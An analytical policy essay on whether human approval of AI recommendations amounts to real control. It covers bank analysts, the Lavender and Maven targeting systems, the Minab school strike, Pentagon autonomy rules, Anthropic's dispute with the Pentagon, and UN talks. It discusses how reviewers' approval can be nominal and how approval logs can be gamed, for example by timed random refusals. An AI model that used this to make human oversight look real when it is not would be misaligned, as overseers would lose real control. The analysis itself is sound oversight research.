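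The choice of options is another early influence. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, reports the complaint that the AI "only shows me one road". Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons often fail to single out a best option, so the complaint deserves to be taken seriously even when the one option shown is good. For example, someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal.

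A bank analyst who sees "Freeze this account" may check the evidence carefully and approve the freeze for good reasons. If the screen had shown "Hold only the suspicious transfers", the same analyst might have approved that for equally good reasons. In that case, the analyst does decide whether to act, but the software, or whoever wrote its ranking rules, chooses the action.

None of the four tests will reveal this if the bank applies them only to the proposals on the screen. Even A's perfect catch rate covers only wrong freezes, and a freeze isn't wrong just because a hold would also have been reasonable. The bank could find out by showing different analysts different options for the same case. It could also have analysts write down what they would do before they see the recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests, and count how often they change their minds. If nearly everyone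 writes "hold" and then approves "freeze", what the screen shows is determining the decision.

### Isn't a lawful signature enough?

A defender of signatures could reply that they exist to establish who is responsible for a freeze, which courts and customers need to know. A signature can do this even if the signer didn't read what they approved, just as people are bound by contracts they never read. Signers who know they will be blamed also have a reason to read carefully, and are at fault if they don't.

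This is a good argument about liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some legal liability requires only a causal link, though criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. The argument is weaker about who made the decision. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary HR executive with final authority over hiring. An accredited AI system advises him to reject an applicant called April, and he does. The system is biased against Black women, but it doesn't show its reasoning, and Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't.

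Herbert signed the rejection, but on this account he isn't to blame for the discrimination, because he couldn't have known about it. He also can't explain the rejection to April, since he knows only what the system recommended. The rejection doesn't reflect his values either. Kozlovski says Herbert effectively becomes a messenger delivering the system's verdict.

Herbert acted in good faith, but a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds knows that nobody has read the files. This doctor is more like the drunk driver, who chose to be in that position, and the signature does show whom to blame. Some of the blame may still belong to the employer who set the pace, and Douer and Meyer warn that people in such roles can become "moral crumple zones", who bear the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human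 Control* similarly rejects a rule in automated warfare that merely requires an operator somewhere in the process, because the operator often has too little time and sees only what the system provides.

### If it is a matter of degree, where is the line?

Most of what these tests measure comes in degrees. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking, which is how well a system responds to its controllers' reasons, as a matter of degree. One could therefore object that "nominal" is just a label for approvals somebody dislikes.

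A hypothetical fourth analyst, D, rejects 15 of the 30 wrong freezes and 15 correct ones. D has the same override rate as A and B and a catch rate of 50 percent. D's answers carry about 0.05 bits per case, roughly a quarter of what A's carry, and no formula can determine whether that is enough.

But one threshold isn't arbitrary. If a reviewer's answers carry no information about which proposals are wrong, as with B and C, their approval is no safeguard, wherever the threshold is set. Above that point, people have to choose a threshold to suit the purpose, as they do with speed limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect this, saying that each use may in practice need its own reasonable threshold.

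Hsu, a former head of the US regulator of national banks, and colleagues show how approval logs could be used to distinguish real from nominal approval. They sort AI agents in finance into five tiers of autonomy, including one in which a person approves every material action. An agent qualifies for that tier only if the log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If the log shows consistently reflexive approval, the agent moves up to the next tier, regardless of the software's settings. An agent in that higher tier handles the whole task and requests help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

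They set no numerical threshold for "reflexive", and B could pass a check of the log by waiting 20 seconds before each random refusal, though their planted proposals would expose B. The rule still rightly classifies the system by what its reviewers do, so a bank can't get a lower tier just by adding an approval button.

Even a reviewer who is clearly above the line may not be worth having. A device that approves everything would freeze 15 honest customers' accounts that D keeps open, but it would also freeze 15 accounts that D leaves open to thieves. If a missed theft does more harm than a wrong freeze, the bank's customers would be better off with the device.

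## What is known about human approval in AI-assisted targeting?

An army can't undo an air strike the way a bank can unfreeze an account, so a nominal approval can do far more harm in targeting. Most of the public evidence about human approval of software-proposed targets concerns two systems. Israeli intelligence officers describe using one, Lavender, in Gaza, and the US military used the other, the Maven Smart System, in its war on Iran in 2026. Nobody has published a catch rate for either. The evidence consists of officers' testimony, official statements and leaks from an unpublished US inquiry, and these often conflict.

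### Lavender

The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation in which six Israeli intelligence officers described their work with AI targeting. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, learned what known militants had in common, and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of the intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine in a book, and suggests looking for people who share a WhatsApp group with a known militant or change phones every few months. One of the magazine's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in a war.

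In the first weeks of the war, according to the officers, the name of a suspected junior militant went through roughly these steps.

| Step | What the software did | What people decided, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Rated residents and listed those above a threshold | Officers set the threshold, and lowered it on days when they ran out of targets |
| Approval | Supplied the name | An officer checked that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice |
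| Tracking | Sent an alert when the person came home | Officers chose which names to track, and marked the house for bombing after the alert |
| Civilian harm | Estimated how many civilians lived in the house | The army had fixed in advance how many civilians a strike could kill, at one time 15 or 20 |

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target at the approval step and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human". The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

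More time for this check would not have helped much. Officers checked that the target was a man because Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The new user would pass the check whether the officer listened for 20 seconds or an hour, so the check, as designed, could catch almost none of these mistakes.

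About two weeks into the war, army intelligence staff checked several hundred of the Lavender software's targets by hand and found that it was right about their link to Hamas 90 percent of the time. After that, officers were to treat its output essentially as an order. People had made a decision about the list as a whole, accepting that one name in ten would be wrong. This case fits Wood's argument that people can control a machine by setting its limits, but it also shows that such control can be real and still very lax.

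At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one officer working ten hours a day could approve all of them in three weeks. If 10 percent were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. An article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The real figure could be higher, because a lower threshold adds weaker cases, which the sample may not have included. Not everyone on the list was bombed, so this isn't a count of people killed by mistake.

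Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said it wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a junior militant. B. trusted a statistical machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s argument is serious, since grief and anger can also lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. But B. compared the machine with a bad human judge, and the army could have paired it with an analyst who had time to look at the evidence.

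### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI to pick out terrorists or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said analysts have orders to verify independently that each target is lawful. It also told +972 Magazine that it assesses each target individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm.

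*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test either version without access to the systems. The officers are anonymous, and their dates don't fit together well. The army reportedly authorised the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that the list grew a few weeks later to include everyone Lavender had marked.

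In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He stressed that people make the final decision, but a system that ranks people by that resemblance does seem to predict who is a militant, which also casts doubt on the denial.

The military describes the check that its directives require, while the officers describe the check they say they carried out, so the two sides disagree less about the rules than about the practice. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the accounts partly compatible and argues that the question is what happens after the machine's initial screening. It argues that Lavender could be a useful starting point if there were enough analysts to investigate every name.

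If a proper investigation took two hours, investigating 37,000 names would take 74,000 hours, or 370 analysts working ten hours a day for 20 days. An army without that many analysts can investigate fewer people or spend less time on each.

### How a recommendation reaches a weapon in Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir is the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the system works. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellites and drones.

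In the Pentagon's demonstrations, an image-recognition model finds a possible target and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts are responsible for checking such labels. A user then selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could attack it, by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. On paper this is an approval gate, because a person has to act at least twice before anything is fired, and there is no countdown like the one Patriot's crews faced.

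A planned bombing campaign involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the process as the journalist Shashank Joshi describes it:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike.
3. A specialist matches targets with available weapons.
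4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for the units that will attack.

The last four of the six sets of people mostly work from what the intelligence staff put in the database at step 2. A lawyer who reads there that a building is a naval barracks will give advice about a naval barracks. Unless somebody goes back to the original evidence, the four later steps may add very little protection.

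Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. It describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an add-on that helps users work with Maven's other parts and doesn't directly recommend targets. US officials gave The New York Times (2026) a similar account, but said Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, says instead that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The difference may be partly one of wording, since an officer can easily turn a point of interest into a target.

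### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the US military used the Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, "or one every 3.6 seconds".

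It is tempting to read these figures as the time someone had to think about each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that would be the time per target only if one person checked all of them, one after another. The average depends on how many people were checking:

| People checking at any moment | Average working time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
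| 200 | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Nobody has said publicly how many people reviewed targets for the first day in Iran.

Even with that number, the table would give only a rough estimate. Staff had much more time per target if they approved many of the targets weeks before the war, and less if they also rejected thousands of other proposals that day. If three people had to check every target in turn, each had only a third of the time shown.

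Software that speeds up targeting can also leave analysts more time to check each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analyst could think about each target for up to 33 times as long. But a commander can also use the saved time to attack more targets, and a tenfold increase in strikes suggests that at least some of it was used that way.

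### The school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 people killed, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave the same figure. UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a Military Times article reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Two lower figures count only children. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives about 120, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives at least 123.

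Two US officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school became a target. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

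The US government had some of the information it needed. According to the Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but investigators found that others missed it and that the relevant computer systems didn't exchange data. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

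Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common kind of human error, not new technology. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation lists overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline makes the much stronger claim that the Pentagon blames AI.

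There is some independent evidence of the cuts. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun to shut down its legally required programme for reducing civilian harm.

People and software could both be to blame for the strike. Someone failed to update a record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and someone approved it. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Without one, a reviewer could have approved the strike even after spending much longer on the decision.

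CNN's account makes the failure harder to excuse. If the reviewers received a software warning that the information was old, they had a reason to doubt it. They would also have ignored a correct warning from the software, which isn't simple automation bias. They may instead have put too much trust in an old database entry written by a person.

### Who made the final decision?

In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the Minab school strike, citing the pending investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed that the command uses AI but says that humans make the final decisions to strike, a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations noted. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike.

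Both men's statements could be true but not very informative, since Cigna's doctors also made the final decision on every claim they denied. The men's statements address the causal test, but critics are mostly asking whether the person had the time and information to refuse.

*Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the "red lines" AI companies draw around fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and divert attention from the decision-support tools that already help to select and prioritise targets. The geographer Craig Jones, quoted by Vision of Humanity, thinks Maven has made some decisions quicker than "the speed of thought". Like the 3.6-second figure, this description doesn't show how long each reviewer had, because the number of reviewers isn't given.

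Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not guarantee human control, because AI is doing more of the work of finding and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that attack by themselves. The hearing was probably the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses listed there came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, which may help explain why the hearing leaned towards the critics.

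### Is Maven itself a weapon?

Under Blanchard and Bruun's definitions, Maven is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, because somebody has to act on its output. David Deptula, a retired air force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, makes a similar distinction in Task & Purpose, a military news site. For him, the critical question is whether AI supports or controls the process that leads to a strike.

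People who call Maven a weapons system can reply that it does much more than advise. The same program finds the target, ranks the forces that could attack it and sends the order. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Operators can't aim a missile without this kind of information, so it seems artificial to inspect the missile carefully but treat the software as ordinary office software.

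The reply is a convincing reason to test Maven as thoroughly as a weapon, but it doesn't show that Maven is autonomous. A rifle is a weapon even though a person pulls the trigger every time, so calling Maven a weapon doesn't settle whether its users are really making the decisions. It would be better to ask that about each use of Maven, because an analyst who spends a day studying a bunker and a crew that accepts the top-ranked target every few minutes may be using the same software.

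### Could such tools protect civilians?

Supporters think AI can make targeting more accurate as well as faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. He added that this is of little use if analysts still have to work with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026).

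The Minab strike shows how connecting separate systems could help human reviewers. An analyst's note, newer satellite images and the school's website all existed before the strike. Software that linked them to the target record could have shown a reviewer within seconds that the building was now a school, which might have saved the children there.

But better information helps only if somebody acts on it, and if CNN's sources are right, people had already ignored one set of warnings. The number of mistakes also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and 4 percent of the strikes are mistakes. If new software cuts the error rate to 1 percent but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, the number of mistakes rises from four a day to ten.

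A supporter could answer that the army would have struck all 1,000 targets eventually. In that case, the old method would have led to 40 mistakes over ten days, and the software prevents 30 of them. The software's effect on the total number of mistakes therefore depends on whether faster targeting brings forward attacks that would have happened anyway or adds new ones. According to B., officers in Gaza who ran out of targets lowered the threshold to get more, which suggests that it adds new ones.

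### Records that would settle it

Several records would show whether the approvals in either war were nominal. The time each reviewer spent on each target would replace the guesses in the table above. The number of proposals that reviewers rejected or changed would help only alongside a count of how many proposals were wrong. Saved copies of what the reviewer saw would show the age of the images, any warnings and whether the underlying evidence was available. If either military has mixed false targets into a training exercise, the results would show how often reviewers caught them.

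Neither military has published these records. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. In early November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for Congress to ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians (2026, *Questions for Congress*).

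Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A screenshot may reveal what a satellite can see, and an enemy who knew why reviewers usually reject targets could make real targets look like ones to reject. Aggregate figures are less sensitive. It is hard to see how Iran would benefit from knowing whether American reviewers spent an average of four minutes or 40 on each target, or what share of targets they rejected.

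For Minab, a single record of what the reviewer's screen showed might be enough to assess the human approval. If the screen showed an old image labelled as a military compound, with no warning or link to anything newer, the approval added almost nothing to what was already in the database. If it showed a warning that the image was years out of date, the reviewer had a reason to stop the strike, and investigators would need to find out who had taught the reviewer to dismiss the warning.

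## Do rules on autonomous weapons cover targets that a human approves?

Most rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to the strike on the Minab school if a person approved it, however little that person knew about the building. Governments usually define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Approval counts as intervention, so a system can fall outside the definition because a person clicked once to approve the target.

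### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and sorts weapons by what the operator has to do.

| Category | Definition | Do senior officials have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator" | No |
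| Autonomous | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Operator-supervised (a kind of autonomous weapon) | Lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable | Yes, unless it defends people or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles |

The Pentagon therefore separates semi-autonomous from operator-supervised weapons roughly where Baum and Laux separate a gate from a switch. Patriot is semi-autonomous when its crew has to order each launch, and operator-supervised when it fires unless they stop it. When officials decide whether a weapon needs their approval, they treat one with both modes as autonomous, though Patriot would probably qualify for the exception to the approval requirement.

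Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The definition sets no minimum time or evidence for that decision. A weapon would still appear to meet the definition if the operator approved every target the software suggested, as Analyst C approved all 1,000 freezes at the bank.

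The directive contains no test of whether an operator's control is real, so an office that wanted to avoid the senior review could cite the "approve" button as evidence of control. A lawyer could reasonably object that C doesn't control any decision, so the weapon doesn't meet the definition.

A person can also select many targets at once. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it can't be every tank of a certain model. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, because the group that a person selected no longer exists.

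The same drone can fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But in 2023 its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. Under the directive, a weapon is exempt from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone with such a mode wouldn't qualify for this exemption, even if crews were told to approve every attack.

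The directive doesn't cover targeting software such as Maven at all, because it applies only to weapon systems. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this excludes the software where the important decisions increasingly happen. They would extend the definition to any software that directs weapons and can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their change would cover a program that sends drones to attack on its own, but not one that needs a person to click first, even if that approval is only nominal.

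### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

One requirement does apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

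The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, compares a system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area with a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) over a crowded city. The first may need less human input at the moment of firing. Someone can exercise the required judgment before launch by deciding where the weapon may go and what it may attack.

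The policy therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, researchers and world leaders keep citing a requirement that doesn't exist. Nor does the directive require people to select all of a weapon's targets. Defense One says Pentagon policy does, but it may be describing how the military was using Maven.

There is a good argument for the flexible standard, because a rule strict enough for a city might get a ship's crew killed by an incoming missile. But the standard only requires designers to make judgment possible. If an operator has the time and evidence to judge targets but approves them all unread, that doesn't show the design was wrong. The directive also requires understandable screens, data sources that staff can audit, and trained operators. These requirements help with the capacity test, but they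 don't show how many wrong targets operators would catch.

Officials can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that requirement without anyone approving its actions beforehand.

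### Anthropic's red line

A dispute in early 2026 tested how much protection the usual definition gives. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon resisted both restrictions and wanted access for "any lawful use", according to Mako and Al-Thani.

Anthropic justified the first restriction by saying that current models aren't reliable enough to run such weapons. Blanchard and Bruun's comparison supports this concern, because AI systems can fail in ways that users don't predict or notice, and an autonomous weapon acts on the mistake immediately.

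The government holds that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military fights. The White House memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on. It also makes commanders accountable for how the military uses AI. Soldiers could be in danger if a company withdrew a tool during an operation, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Bondar and Mande make a similar argument for government ownership of the software that coordinates drones, which they compare to the nuclear arsenal.

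The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them, which Anthropic's restriction would not have done. That makes it less convincing to argue that the restriction was unnecessary because Pentagon policy already protects human judgment. OpenAI's agreement refers to existing policy on human control. How much that protects depends partly on whether the Pentagon can change the policy later without breaking the agreement.

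By June the dispute had become a legal battle. The White House memorandum directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people took this as a response to Anthropic.

Meanwhile, the military was reportedly using Claude in the war on Iran. Accounts conflict, but one says Claude suggested all 1,000 targets on the first day. Even that would not have crossed Anthropic's line if a person approved each target, no matter how long they spent reviewing it.

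Critics think this shows that Anthropic drew the line in the wrong place. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the line makes the mere presence of an approving human look like the main safeguard. In Villar's view, people can still judge for themselves when software only displays information. But Villar argues that software that generates target profiles has already selected the facts treated as relevant, so the operator who receives a finished target lacks the context to judge whether attacking it is lawful. Villar concludes that militaries use decision support partly to make controversial targeting look legitimate.

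Villar is right that approval alone guarantees very little, but goes too far in suggesting that generated targets prevent people from judging. An analyst who receives a suggested target can still learn a lot about it by spending an afternoon on the original images. People can also hand over finished targets without context. The Minab school was apparently in the database because nobody had updated an old record. The information and time a reviewer has seem to matter more than whether a person or a program wrote the list.

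Anthropic's line is also more practical, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a weapon waits for approval, whereas a software company probably can't tell how carefully officers in a military headquarters read their screens. A stricter contract could require the military to plant false targets, measure how many its reviewers catch and share the results, but the Pentagon had just refused a much simpler condition.

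### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that decisions require consensus among the 128 member states, and that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

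The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether it should be binding until it is drafted. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

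Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts still have time to change the definition, and its wording matters a lot for decision support.

The experts' working definition, which Villar quotes, covers weapons combined with "technological components" if the whole can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Software that only recommends targets isn't a weapon, so on its own it falls outside the definition. It might count as one of the "technological components" if somebody connected it to a launcher. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire-control systems so that the AI can aim a weapon automatically.

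Even then, a required approval would probably keep the combination outside the definition, because the operator intervenes before the attack. The quoted words don't specify how much intervention is enough. One government could argue that a reflexive click doesn't count as intervention, but another that relied on such clicks would answer that its operator could have rejected the target.

The draft also contains a more demanding phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At the experts' session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported making either that or "meaningful human control" a binding standard. A nominal approval might well fail such a standard. But if the standard applies only to weapons that meet the definition, it would not cover a weapon whose targets a human nominally approves, because that approval keeps the weapon outside the definition.

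American diplomats refused the term "human control" at that session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". They argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put militaries that follow it at a disadvantage against enemies that don't. A good-faith standard wouldn't rule out nominal approval, though, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name may sincerely believe that the software is right. Mako and Al-Thani see real advantages in flexibility, but think it needs to be supported by minimum review procedures, better explanations from the software and stricter control of high-risk functions. The five-second minimum proposed to Congress would be a weak example of such a review procedure.

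### Should the talks include decision support?

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments. The first is to bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons. The best argument for this is that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in use, as with Patriot's two modes. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision-support software can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves what it recommends. The experts in Geneva have also spent years discussing what people need to know and do when they use autonomous weapons.

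But armies also use decision support for much besides weapons, such as planning supplies, predicting conflicts and running war games. If the experts covered all of these uses, they might have little time for any of them. Participants in the talks have also mostly avoided treating AI differently from other technology, which makes the talks a poor place to discuss problems specific to AI.

The second option is to hold separate talks on decision support. Its main advantage is that governments could address problems that begin long before an attack, such as mass surveillance of the people whose data the software uses. They could borrow from rules on AI in hospitals and policing, and consider human rights law as well as the laws of war. But the new talks would require time and expertise, and the two sets of talks might produce contradictory rules for a system like Patriot.

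Under the third option, governments would discuss military AI in general and make no special rules for decision support. This is the most flexible approach, and it avoids arguments over which label fits a system. It could also suit governments that expect the technology to change before they finish a definition. But it would probably produce general principles with few detailed measures against problems such as automation bias.

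Blanchard and Bruun think that the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice will depend on what governments are willing to do. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

A narrower version of the first course looks most useful for dealing with nominal approval. The experts could leave supply planning and war games to other talks, and add that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person has the time, evidence and authority to refuse. The rules would then cover weapons whose targets a person approves only nominally, without treating every military database as a weapon.

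One serious objection is that governments would have to prove that their approvals were real, and the necessary records might reveal how they choose targets. Another is that, under the consensus rule, a government that wanted no agreement could spend the two years disputing how much time is enough. Supporters of a treaty might prefer a clear rule that covers only weapons whose targets no human approves, because a more ambitious rule might never pass.

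### What the law already asks of the person who approves

The laws of war apply to an attack whether or not the weapon counts as autonomous. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, which is the duty most relevant to someone deciding whether to approve a target.

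Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets aren't civilian. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is civilian. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but the Red Cross considers these duties part of customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol.

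An officer who approves a target is deciding on an attack, so they can't leave the duty to the software. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that legal responsibility stays with humans and that the law lets people rely on automated tools only up to a point, but nobody has settled exactly where that point is.

These judgments are difficult partly because many of them depend on what is happening at the time. Villar gives the example of a civilian who takes part in the fighting and loses legal protection only while doing so. A man who carried ammunition on Monday may have regained that protection by Thursday. A high score based on months of phone records can't show what he is doing when the officer approves the strike, so the officer needs more recent evidence.

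"Feasible" means practical in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew with 15 seconds can't do much to check an object on the radar, but the planners of a bombing campaign usually have time to check their targets. At Minab, comparing old and new satellite images was probably feasible, and if CNN's sources are right, the software had even flagged the old intelligence for officials to verify again.

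Lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking 1,000 targets more carefully if the army chose the number of targets and the pace. Amoroso and colleagues would call that shortage of time induced. The duty of precaution also applies to people who plan attacks, so a commander who allows 20 seconds per target may be more to blame than the officer who approves each one in that time. The commander's best defence would be a real military reason for the speed, such as launchers that were about to move.

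This duty covers nominal approvals much better than the definitions of autonomous weapons do, but it is harder to enforce. It doesn't specify a catch rate or a minimum review time, and a court would have to reconstruct what each person knew. Blanchard and Bruun point out that responsibility for such systems can be spread over many people, from the designers to the final user, and that it can be hard to explain how a recommendation came about.

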